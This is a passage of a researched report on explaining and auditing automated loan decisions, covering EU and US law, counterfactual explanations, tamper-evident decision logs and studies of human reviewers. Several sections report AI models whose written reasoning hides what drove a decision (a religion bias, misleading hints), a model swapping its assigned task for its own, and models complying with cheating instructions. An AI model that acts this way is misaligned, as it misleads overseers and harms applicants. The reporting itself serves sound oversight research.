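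Enforcement may also be weak. Article 86 is not among the duties whose breach can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. National governments can set other penalties, and affected people can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems on the market. In its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and promptly give reasons if they refuse to explain one. Explanations given without a request would help people who don't know that a model was involved. The law firm Covington, whose lawyers represented Dun & Bradstreet, expects courts to draw on the CK ruling when they interpret Article 86.

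### What American lenders have to tell applicants

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send an adverse-action notice. The notice must give specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them, and saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not specific enough.

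According to the official commentary on these rules, giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out a principal reason just because applicants would find it puzzling. The commentary's example of such a reason is the age of the applicant's car. If the refusal was based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

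These rules would serve the loan applicant well. The notice would probably list a late payment and name the data supplier, and the applicant would not have to know that a model existed. The notice would help the night-shift worker less. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the notice might list only "timing of purchases". American law also offers weaker remedies than the GDPR. The applicant can make the agency investigate the false entry, but the federal notice rules do not require the lender to reconsider the loan. The GDPR gives people a right to contest solely automated decisions and have a human review them.

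### Without the late payment

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different to change a decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using these explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A company can produce one by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes, without revealing how the model works. The Court of Justice similarly suggested telling CK how different data would have changed the result.

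Call the applicant's file x and its score f(x), which is 570. A computer looks for an alternative file, x′, that would have passed and is otherwise as similar as possible:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 600

Suppose a lender rejects a loan applicant whose file lists a late payment. If removing that payment would raise the score enough for approval, the lender could tell the applicant, "Without the late payment, your score would have been 615 and we would have approved the loan." An applicant who has never paid late can immediately see that the file is wrong.

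But other changes would also have been enough. Suppose the model adds 5 points for every extra 1,000 of income and 10 points for every 1,000 less of card debt. To compare such different changes, Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each one by how much that item typically varies from person to person, using a measure called the median absolute deviation. With invented figures for the lender's customers, the distances are:

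| Change to the file | New score | Typical variation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income higher by 6,000 | 600 | 12,000 | 0.5 |
| Card debt lower by 3,000 | 600 | 4,000 | 0.75 |
| One late payment fewer | 615 | 1 (set by the lender) | 1 |

The lender had to set the last figure itself because most of its customers have no late payments, so the typical variation is zero and cannot be used as a divisor. Choosing 1 makes the pay rise the smallest change. The lender would then truthfully tell the applicant that an extra 6,000 of income would have secured the loan, and the applicant might spend a year looking for a better-paid job while the false entry stayed in the file. If the lender chose 4 instead, the distance for the late payment would be 0.25 and the applicant would see the error. Choosing 0.1 would raise that distance to 10, making the late payment even less likely to appear in the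 explanation.

### Who chooses the explanation

The lender in this example did not mean to hide anything. Huang and Grote warn that a company could also deliberately give only the true counterfactuals that suit it, a practice called "explanation hacking". A lender has an obvious reason to give an applicant advice about income rather than evidence that it relied on a false record.

Giving people every counterfactual is not practical either. Huang and Grote describe a model that rejected a job candidate but would have selected her for an interview if she had been a white man, though not if only her race or only her sex had been different. To rule out discrimination, someone would have to test every combination of protected characteristics. Even if each characteristic could change in only one way, three of them would give 7 combinations and ten would give 1,023.

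Even the right counterfactual may be only the start of a case. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs by employers that used personality tests. If he had learned that a better test result would have got him an interview, he would have known that the test mattered. He would still have needed to show that his illness explained the result and did not affect his work.

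The night-shift worker needs a similar argument. If the lender said that shopping during the day would have led to approval, the worker could reply that the pattern does not fit someone who works at night. But a search for the smallest change would probably return a pay rise here too, because changing the shopping pattern would mean altering dozens of purchases.

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model their own questions, with help from a caseworker who knows what to ask. The worker could then test the effect of shopping at different hours. Caseworkers would cost money, and Huang and Grote accept that companies would have to limit the number of questions, because enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer other people's data.

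To catch false records, they recommend showing people their data and asking whether it is correct. In one of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its figures for her debt and income are wrong. A counterfactual explanation might happen to reveal the error, but showing Aisha her record is simpler. It would have solved the problem before the model produced a score, and it gives the bank no choice of explanations to abuse.

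It would not help the night-shift worker, whose record is accurate. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring as its example, argues that automatically generated explanations are inadequate and that decisions should be justifiable. The worker may understand that late-night shopping lowered the score and still want to know why a lender should be allowed to count it.

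### Whether explanations help in practice

Many experiments measure what people think of an explanation but do not test what they can do with it. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) examined how laypeople perceive explanations in six written scenarios, such as one about a woman whose bank refuses her a loan. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) ran a loan experiment with 267 participants. Explanations made participants feel more fairly informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. These results are reasons to offer explanations and appeals, but a polite explanation that left out the real reason for a refusal, such as a late payment, might also have seemed fair.

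People can prefer explanations that help them less. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested explanations on people using a model's predictions about business processes. Counterfactual explanations improved their performance but scored lower on satisfaction and simplicity than rule-based explanations. No explanation style significantly changed participants' confidence in their decisions. The participants' position was more like the reviewer's than the applicant's, so the result is only indirect evidence about people who want to challenge a refusal.

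Some of the best evidence on finding errors comes from an older study that did not involve explaining a model. In the study, which the US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012, 1,001 consumers checked their credit reports with a researcher's help. About a quarter found an error that might matter to a lender, and about a fifth got at least one report changed after disputing it. For roughly one in twenty, the correction raised their credit score enough to move them into a better risk category. This supports Huang and Grote's advice to show people their records, and perhaps also their case for caseworkers, since people checking alone might have found less. But the study did not test whether corrected reports would lead lenders who had refused these people to reverse their decisions.

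## Whether decision logs can show why a decision was made

A lender can explain a loan refusal, or show the applicant the data behind it, only if somebody kept a record. A decision log records the inputs, system version, output and human actions behind a decision at the time it is made. A log can settle many disputes about what happened. Whether it can also show why a system reached its decision depends on what the log contains and the kind of system.

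### An entry for the refused loan

The lender's entry for the refused applicant might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:05 | When did the model score the application? |
| System version | Scoring model 4.2 | Which model produced the score? |
| Policy version | Lending policy 11, approved by the board | Which rule turned the score into a refusal, and who set it? |
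| Inputs | Income, card debt, one late payment | What did the model count? |
| Source of each input | Late payment: from the data supplier, matched on name and date of birth; the account's address differs from the applicant's | Where did each fact come from, and is it about this person? |
| Score and cut-off | 570 and 600 | How far short did the applicant fall? |
| Reviewer's screen | Score, cut-off and a recommendation to refuse | What could the reviewer have noticed? |
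| Time spent | 40 seconds | Could the reviewer have checked anything? |
| Override and reason | None | Did anyone disagree with the model, and why? |
| Notice sent | 4 March: "score below our minimum" | What did the applicant learn? |

A second applicant with the same income and debt might really have paid late and gone through the same process. The two entries would match in every important field except the source. Only that field would let an investigator see that the first applicant's late payment probably belongs to someone else. The lender might easily leave it out, because the model can compute a score without it. If the field contained only "data supplier", the investigator would know whom to ask but not what was wrong.

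The fields about the reviewer are just as easy to omit. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions miss many serious failures, because these come from how people delegate work and oversee it. It proposes a minimum record of that delegation and oversight. Without one, a log entry of "confirmed by reviewer" doesn't show whether the review took 40 seconds or an hour.

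### Detecting later changes

After a complaint, the manager of the review desk might be tempted to change 40 seconds to ten minutes. The lender can make such changes detectable with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single character produces a different code, and finding other data with the same code is practically impossible. In a chained log, the computer calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

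hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Suppose the refusal is entry 212 and the log has since grown to 5,000 entries. Changing the reviewer's time alters h₂₁₂ and every later hash through h₅₀₀₀. An auditor who already holds a copy of h₅₀₀₀ can recalculate the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches the copy. If nobody outside the lender holds a copy, the manager can hide the change by recalculating every hash from h₂₁₂ onward. The lender therefore has to send its latest hash to an outsider regularly, perhaps once a day.

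The chain does not show that an entry was true when it was logged. The stranger's late payment was already in the file when the lender logged it, so the chain would only confirm that nobody had changed it since. It also cannot reveal something that nobody logged, such as a phone call in which the manager told the reviewer to hurry.

### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the lender had instead given the whole application to an AI agent, which asked a second agent to collect the applicant's credit file. The second agent searched the data supplier's records by name and date of birth but not address. This mistake would be visible in a log of the tool call that included the search terms, but not in a log that recorded only "credit file retrieved".

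*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what to record each time one agent gives another a task. Each entry identifies both agents, the task, the permissions that came with it and the outcome. It also includes an identifier for the task that led to this one and another shared by every task in the workflow. If a lender's agent asks a second agent to search some records, an investigator can use these entries to trace the search back to the lender's original instruction and check whether the second agent had permission to search those records.

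Decision logs also need to identify a responsible person. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier, tied to its model version and configuration, and a designated human owner who is accountable for it. Naming an owner is of little use if that person can't change what the agent is allowed to do.

When the agents belong to different companies, each company may hold only part of the trail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping the parts consistent. That works if the lender coordinates all the agents. If the lender's agent contacts the data supplier's agent directly, the two companies would have to agree beforehand on shared identifiers.

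### What the AI Act will require

Three articles of the AI Act deal with logs. For credit scoring they apply from 2 December 2027, after the postponement.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor how the system works in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification logs, which must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit scoring, so it does not expressly require those logs to include the source field or the reviewer's 40 seconds.

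Articles 19 and 26 require developers and deployers respectively to keep the automatic logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, as artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out for developers. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documents that financial services law already requires, so the lender may have to keep them for longer. Six months would often be too short. CK's dispute over a phone contract, for example, continued for more than five years after she first won.

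Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, according to the European Commission's text. The applicant would then know that a log probably exists. But none of the three articles gives the applicant a right to see it, although the GDPR's right of access may cover the personal data in it.

Technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail, but they are late. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, reached its final draft in spring 2026. A European standard that builds on it, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment at about the same time. Neither was finished in June. The European standard is the one intended to help companies show that they comply with the Act. Its topics include how to choose which events to log and what deployers need for monitoring, according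 to VDE, a German technology association. iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970, which would leave companies less than six months to apply it.

### From a record to a cause

Even a complete log lists what came before a decision without showing which part affected the outcome. In the original loan case, a reader can find the reason with simple arithmetic, because the model deducts a fixed 45 points for a late payment. The night-shift worker's log would list dozens of purchases, their times and a low score, but it would not identify the midnight purchases as the reason for that score.

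To find the reason, someone has to change the purchase times and rerun the version of the model that scored the worker. The model keeps learning, so the lender needs a stored copy of that version. To find out where the model learned the pattern, the developer also needs records of the training data. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends unique identifiers for datasets and for each run that produces a model.

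Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, combine a secure log with reruns to trace the causes of an incident involving several AI agents. Their system works in five steps:

1. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. A chained record stores them.
2. After an incident, the system sets aside instructions whose effects never reached the outcome.
3. It looks for the smallest set of remaining instructions or omissions that would have to change to avert the harm. If changing one is enough, that one gets a grade of 1. If two instructions were each sufficient to cause the harm, both would have to change, and each gets ½.
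4. It reruns the events with the suspected causes changed, to confirm that the harm would not have occurred.
5. It checks whether the agent or person behind each cause broke a duty that the operator had registered in advance.

The grades need not add up to 1. In the loan case, either removing the late payment or having the reviewer override the decision would have prevented the refusal, so the data supplier and the reviewer could each get a 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem therefore does not apply to such grades.

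Du and Chen tested the system on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, with deliberately planted faults. They measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones. The error was 0.159 for their system and 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. This comparison favors their system, because the "correct" grades came from the same theory of responsibility that it uses. Under that theory, at least 95% of the failures had more than one cause, so a method that names a single culprit was unlikely to do well. An existing method that divides responsibility among several agents came much closer, with an error of 0.223.

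In one pair of robot accidents that Du and Chen simulated, the logs were identical, and the only difference was whether a second command had taken effect in the physical world. Anyone who relied on the log alone would have to give the same answer for both accidents and would be wrong about one. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, language models reading the logs blamed someone every time, even though they could answer "none", while Du and Chen's system never blamed anyone.

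When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record, the forgeries framed an innocent party in all 450 attempts but had no effect on the signed version. Signatures do not stop someone from signing a harmful or false message, however. For example, the data supplier could sign the stranger's late payment in good faith.

On a separate set of 184 logs from systems that could not be rerun, the system lost its advantage over the language models. It identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for the language models. The evidence suggests that much of the benefit comes from being able to rerun events, though all of it comes from simulations and test problems, not from companies' own systems.

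The results also depended heavily on the standard of conduct. When Du and Chen changed only that standard, the finding on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. A rerun can show that the late payment caused the refusal, but people still have to decide whether the supplier should have compared addresses before sending it.

### When a model states its reasons

A lender might assess applications with a language model instead of a scoring formula. The model can write out its reasoning before it decides, and the lender could save that text in the log. The text is another output of the model and may leave out something that influenced the decision, even though it would look like the explanation that a scoring formula lacks.

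In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning a language model writes down shows what influenced its decision. They gave seven models 2,500 synthetic loan applications, changing one detail at a time and comparing the decisions. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, refused one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved. It did not mention religion in either case.

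Across all the applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 more approvals in 2,500. It cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses where the decision changed. The effect is small, and the models did cite many other factors that influenced them. But each refusal came with a plausible financial reason, so nobody could have found the effect of religion by reading a single log entry. The researchers found it only by comparing thousands of pairs.

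Other studies plant a misleading hint in a question and check whether the model admits to using it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that reasoning models often disclosed such hints in less than a fifth of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models followed a misleading hint. He searched separately for words related to the hint in the models' working notes and in their final answers:

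| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Notes and answer | 32.4% |
| Notes only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A log that kept only the final answers would have omitted the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. Saving the notes as well would have reduced the share to about an eighth. Young's word search is crude, since a model's output can paraphrase a hint, or include one of the words without indicating that the hint influenced the answer. The share of cases in which the hint appeared in the notes but not in the answer was 19.6% for one model and 94.7% for another.

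A decision log also needs to include the instructions the model was given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on tasks that required faithfulness to a given source. Claude's reasoning often dismissed the source as misinformation and then departed from it. Someone who read only the reasoning might think the model had been responsibly cautious, but the original instruction shows that it had replaced the task with a different one.

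An investigator can still use a model's stated reasons as leads to check. If the stated reason for a decision is high debt, the investigator can lower the debt and see whether the model changes its decision. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other language models, though that work used only one kind of hint.

Asking the model for its reasons afterwards is no substitute for such a check. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. The models improved, but a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well. The researchers found no evidence that a model has special access to its own reasons.

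### Who holds the evidence

The lender has to answer the applicant's questions, but it may not have the records it needs. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), points out that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents or thresholds behind a particular result. Several suppliers may each hold part of this information. A supplier may also update or replace a model between a decision and a complaint, so nobody can rerun the version that made the decision.

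The AI Act only partly solves this problem, because developers and deployers must keep only the logs under their control. If another supplier holds the crucial record, neither article requires the lender or the developer to keep it. A court can order a company to disclose evidence only if someone saved it. The lender has more power before it buys the system, when it can insist on version records, access to the logs and a way to rerun old decisions. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large supplier.

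### The privacy cost

A log detailed enough to explain a refusal contains a lot of sensitive information. The night-shift worker's entry would show where they shopped and when they were awake. The first applicant's entry describes a stranger's debt, so the lender could not hand over the whole source field. It could tell the applicant that the address on the account was different from theirs without revealing it. The log also records how long the reviewer took, to the second. That may expose an impossible workload, but the manager could also use it to demand faster reviews.

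*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping enough information in the main log to establish when and how people used a system, with references to more detailed records elsewhere. It also recommends recording how long the organisation will keep the data. A hash chain suits this approach because it can contain just the hash of the applicant's file, so the lender can later delete the file without breaking the chain. If the hashed data is simple, such as a date of birth, someone could recover it by trying every possibility, so the lender should add a secret random number to the data before calculating the hash.

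After the file is deleted, the chain still shows that it existed, but nobody can use the chain to explain the refusal. That is a good reason to keep the file for as long as the applicant can bring a claim, with strict limits on who may open it, and then delete it.

### How to test a log

Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what a model would do if its input changed. In one of their examples, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The original transcript contained the misleading names, but the researchers needed the experiment to confirm that the names caused the error.

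They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped an AI investigator predict better than it did with the transcript alone. So storing more data about a model's internal workings might not make a log more informative, though better tools might change that.

A lender could test its log in a similar way. It would give the log, but not the model, to an investigator who had no part in building the system and ask them to predict whether particular changes, such as a higher income or different shopping hours, would have reversed a decision. The lender would then rerun the stored model with each change. Some of the changes should involve factors that the stated reasons do not mention. About half of all the changes should leave the decision the same, or an investigator who always answered "yes" would do too well. If the system uses a language model, the lender would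 need to repeat each rerun, because the same input can produce different answers. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of each of their investigations, which involved 5 to 15 experiments, at $1 to $2. A lender could afford that for at least a sample of decisions.

This test is not enough, as the original loan case shows. Without the source field, an investigator could still correctly predict that removing the late payment would have led to approval, but would have no reason to suspect that the payment was someone else's. The lender would also have to plant false records in some test files and check whether the investigator could find them and trace them to whoever supplied them.

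## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

A log could show that the lender's reviewer spent 40 seconds on the refused application, but it would not show whether ten minutes would have changed the decision. Laws that require human oversight assume that a competent reviewer will often notice when a decision is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people automated suggestions, some deliberately wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones they correct.

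### An early case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made with no human involvement, some told officials to use their discretion, and some required oversight to be "meaningful". He argued that the evidence supported none of these approaches.

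Much of that evidence concerned automation bias, which produces two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, someone follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. The lender's reviewer made a commission error only if the screen showed evidence that the late payment was someone else's.

Studies that Green cites found that automation bias persisted after training, and even when people were explicitly told to check the system. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Explaining an algorithm's output did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more.

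American judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding tools that recommended releasing defendants before trial. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. A judge may know something that the tool doesn't, so a higher detention rate does not prove that the judges were wrong, but the racial difference is much harder to defend.

Green concluded that human oversight gives the public a false sense of security. He proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval. But he also mentioned a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. His survey is therefore a good reason not to assume that human review works, but it does not show that review always fails.

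### Which errors people notice

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest experiments on this question. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written these figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

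Participants caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. In another case, the suggested figure was correct, but recognising this took technical knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

The false late payment could have been one of the easier errors to catch. If the lender's screen had shown the address on the late account beside the applicant's, the reviewer would only have had to compare the two. The night-shift worker's refusal is more like the errors that most participants missed, because a reviewer would have had to question what the model had learned.

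The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias, because participants corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort. The half who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall, they judged 68% of the suggestions correctly, compared with 66% for the other participants, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and attitudes to AI.

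The extra work therefore made people less willing to object but no less accurate. Their reluctance could still matter to a lender's customers, because confirming a wrong refusal harms the applicant, while overturning a sound one mostly harms the lender.

Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a chance to win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, but this did not improve their accuracy. Participants who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were no more careful afterwards. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures.

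Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones, so the time they spent did not indicate whether a suggestion was wrong. After adjustment, people who spent longer on the whole task were somewhat more accurate. A logged review time of ten minutes would not show that the reviewer had checked properly, though a time of 40 seconds may show that a proper check was impossible.

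These participants were online workers with little at stake, but professionals miss errors too. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages using replies drafted by AI, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that they caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether a draft said something false or left something out. The simulation was too small for a precise estimate, but medical training clearly did not make the errors easy to spot.

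### A review that improved the result

Human involvement looks better in a study of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, an AI system has first offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies to see how each way of working affected women. They divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

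| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone, if Jobindex had contacted its top candidates automatically | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list and then searched themselves | 0.85 |

The recruiters who used the list improved on it. The candidates they picked from it had a ratio of 0.79, and those they found afterwards had a ratio of 0.88. The balance also became more even at each stage, from the CVs that appeared on recruiters' screens to those they opened and then to the people they contacted.

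Recruiters decided when to use the AI, often according to how hard a vacancy looked, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 might come from the vacancies and not from the method. A fairer comparison is within the vacancies where recruiters used the list. There, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 and the recruiters' final choices 0.85, so the recruiters made the selection more balanced.

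Kaya and Bogers measured fairness between men and women, not accuracy, and a balanced list can still leave out the best candidate. But the study suggests one reason some reviews work better than others. The physicians had a finished draft that they could send unchanged. The recruiters could do more than approve or reject the AI's result, because they could improve it by looking for candidates the AI had missed.

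### Overseeing an agent that takes many steps

An AI agent gives a human reviewer much more to check. If an agent handled a loan application in 60 steps and the reviewer had 40 seconds to check them, they would have less than a second for each step.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents also weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Agents ask for permission so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Agents also produce plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them, so overseers take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. When something goes wrong, the overseer may no longer know what the agent has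 done.

The overseer may also be out of practice. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which, after three months of working with AI, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. That is only one study, but a clinician who is worse at finding tumours unaided is probably also worse at noticing one that the AI has missed.

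Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws much of its evidence about agents from programming and does not measure how many errors overseers miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments in which a scientist worked with a team of agents. The scientist caught 12% of the subordinate agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third.

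Those figures understate how useful the scientist was, because the agents often found errors themselves by checking code and logs. The scientist often caught problems that required scientific judgement, for instance by looking at plots of the results. The lead agent also checked the files and corrected the scientist's mistaken claim that the team had not yet collected any data. A reviewer who catches one error in eight may still be worth having if nothing else would have caught that error, but should not be the only safeguard.

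### Fewer options, less felt responsibility

One way to help an overseer is to remove the dangerous options. *Don't blame me*, the drone experiment, tested this with 274 participants. Each watched ten videos of a delivery drone in difficulty and had seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen always showed six actions, but for some participants an AI system had disabled two, four or five of these actions.

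Participants with only one option chose more accurately and more quickly than everyone else, and felt less morally responsible when the drone crashed. Those with two, four or six options did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy or in how responsible they felt.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the AI always left the correct action available in the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy. Participants with one option could therefore go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time. The result provides little evidence about what would happen if the AI disabled the right action by mistake. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash, so nobody could have prevented it.

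The finding about felt responsibility is more useful. Participants with one option felt less responsible themselves but did not hold the developer more responsible. A lender that reduced its reviewers' job to pressing a single button might therefore find that they cared less about mistakes, without anyone else caring more. But two options were enough to keep people feeling responsible, and designers could abuse this finding by adding a second option that changes nothing.

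### Delegating the dishonest part

People who give instructions to a machine can also feel less responsible for what it does. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game in which participants reported ten die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others told a machine how to report them. The share who were honest depended on how they gave the instructions:

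| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial let people profit from a lie without stating it. The last figure probably exaggerates the effect, because the dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only the most accurate one as honest, so someone who moved it a single notch counted as a partial cheat. Participants could also earn at most 60 cents. But the drop from 95% to 75% occurred even when participants had to specify every false number.

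A machine is also less likely than a person to refuse to cheat. In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. People asked to cheat fully did so in only about 25% to 40% of cases, even though they lost money by refusing, while four language models complied in about 60% to 95% of cases. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may behave differently. The most effective remedy was adding an explicit ban on the specific kind of cheating to the end of the user's instructions.

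The results do not show that people always behave worse when they delegate to AI. In the die game, participants who wrote their instructions in words did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people treated others no less generously when someone had chosen to delegate a decision to a language model than when the model had taken over at random. The main danger seems to be vague instructions. A manager who would never tell a reviewer to refuse sound applicants might still set an agent the goal of minimising losses. The agent might then carry out refusals that a human reviewer might have objected to.

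### Measuring the reviewer's share

How responsible reviewers feel is different from how much they influence decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure that influence, which they call causal responsibility. It asks how much uncertainty about the final decision is left once we know what the automated system did:

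Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final decision and Y is the system's recommendation. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains when we know Y. The result is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the decision, and 1 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose a system recommends refusing half of all applications, and the reviewer follows it 95% of the time, whether it recommends refusal or approval. The calculation goes as follows:

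1. Half of the final decisions are refusals, because 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. Without the recommendation, guessing a decision is like guessing a coin toss, so H(Z) is 1 bit.
2. With the recommendation, we can predict the decision correctly 95% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits.
3. The reviewer's share is 0.29 / 1, or about 0.29.

The lender's reviewer has a smaller share, because the lender sends only refusals for review. If the model recommended refusing half of all applications and the reviewer overturned 2% of those refusals, the reviewer's share would be about 0.07.

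The full definition accounts for everything the system measured and calculated, as well as its recommendation. A reviewer who saw the scores and overturned every refusal with a score of 595 or more, and no others, would appear to have some influence under the simple formula. The full definition would give that reviewer a share of 0, because anyone who knew the scores could predict every decision.

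A high share need not mean good judgement, any more than frequent overrides do. Suppose the system handles 1,000 applications, recommends refusing 500 of them, and is wrong about 25 of the refusals and 25 of the approvals. Different reviewers would have these results:

| What the reviewer does | Reviewer's share | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 0 | 50 |
| Overturns exactly the 50 wrong recommendations | 0.29 | 0 |
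| Overturns 25 refusals and 25 approvals at random | 0.29 | About 95 |
| Ignores the system and tosses a coin | 1 | About 500 |
| Always does the opposite of what the system recommends | 0 | 950 |

The coin-tosser has a higher share than the perfect reviewer. The last reviewer changes every decision but has a share of 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the result.

A low share is more informative, because it shows that the reviewer rarely adds anything to what the system has determined, even if the reviewer formally has the last word. Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon system that needs human involvement before or during an attack, and found that the human share was often low even when people had major roles. A sensible operator relies more on a system that identifies targets better than they do. Douer and Meyer concluded that policies of keeping a human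 in the loop can be misleading.

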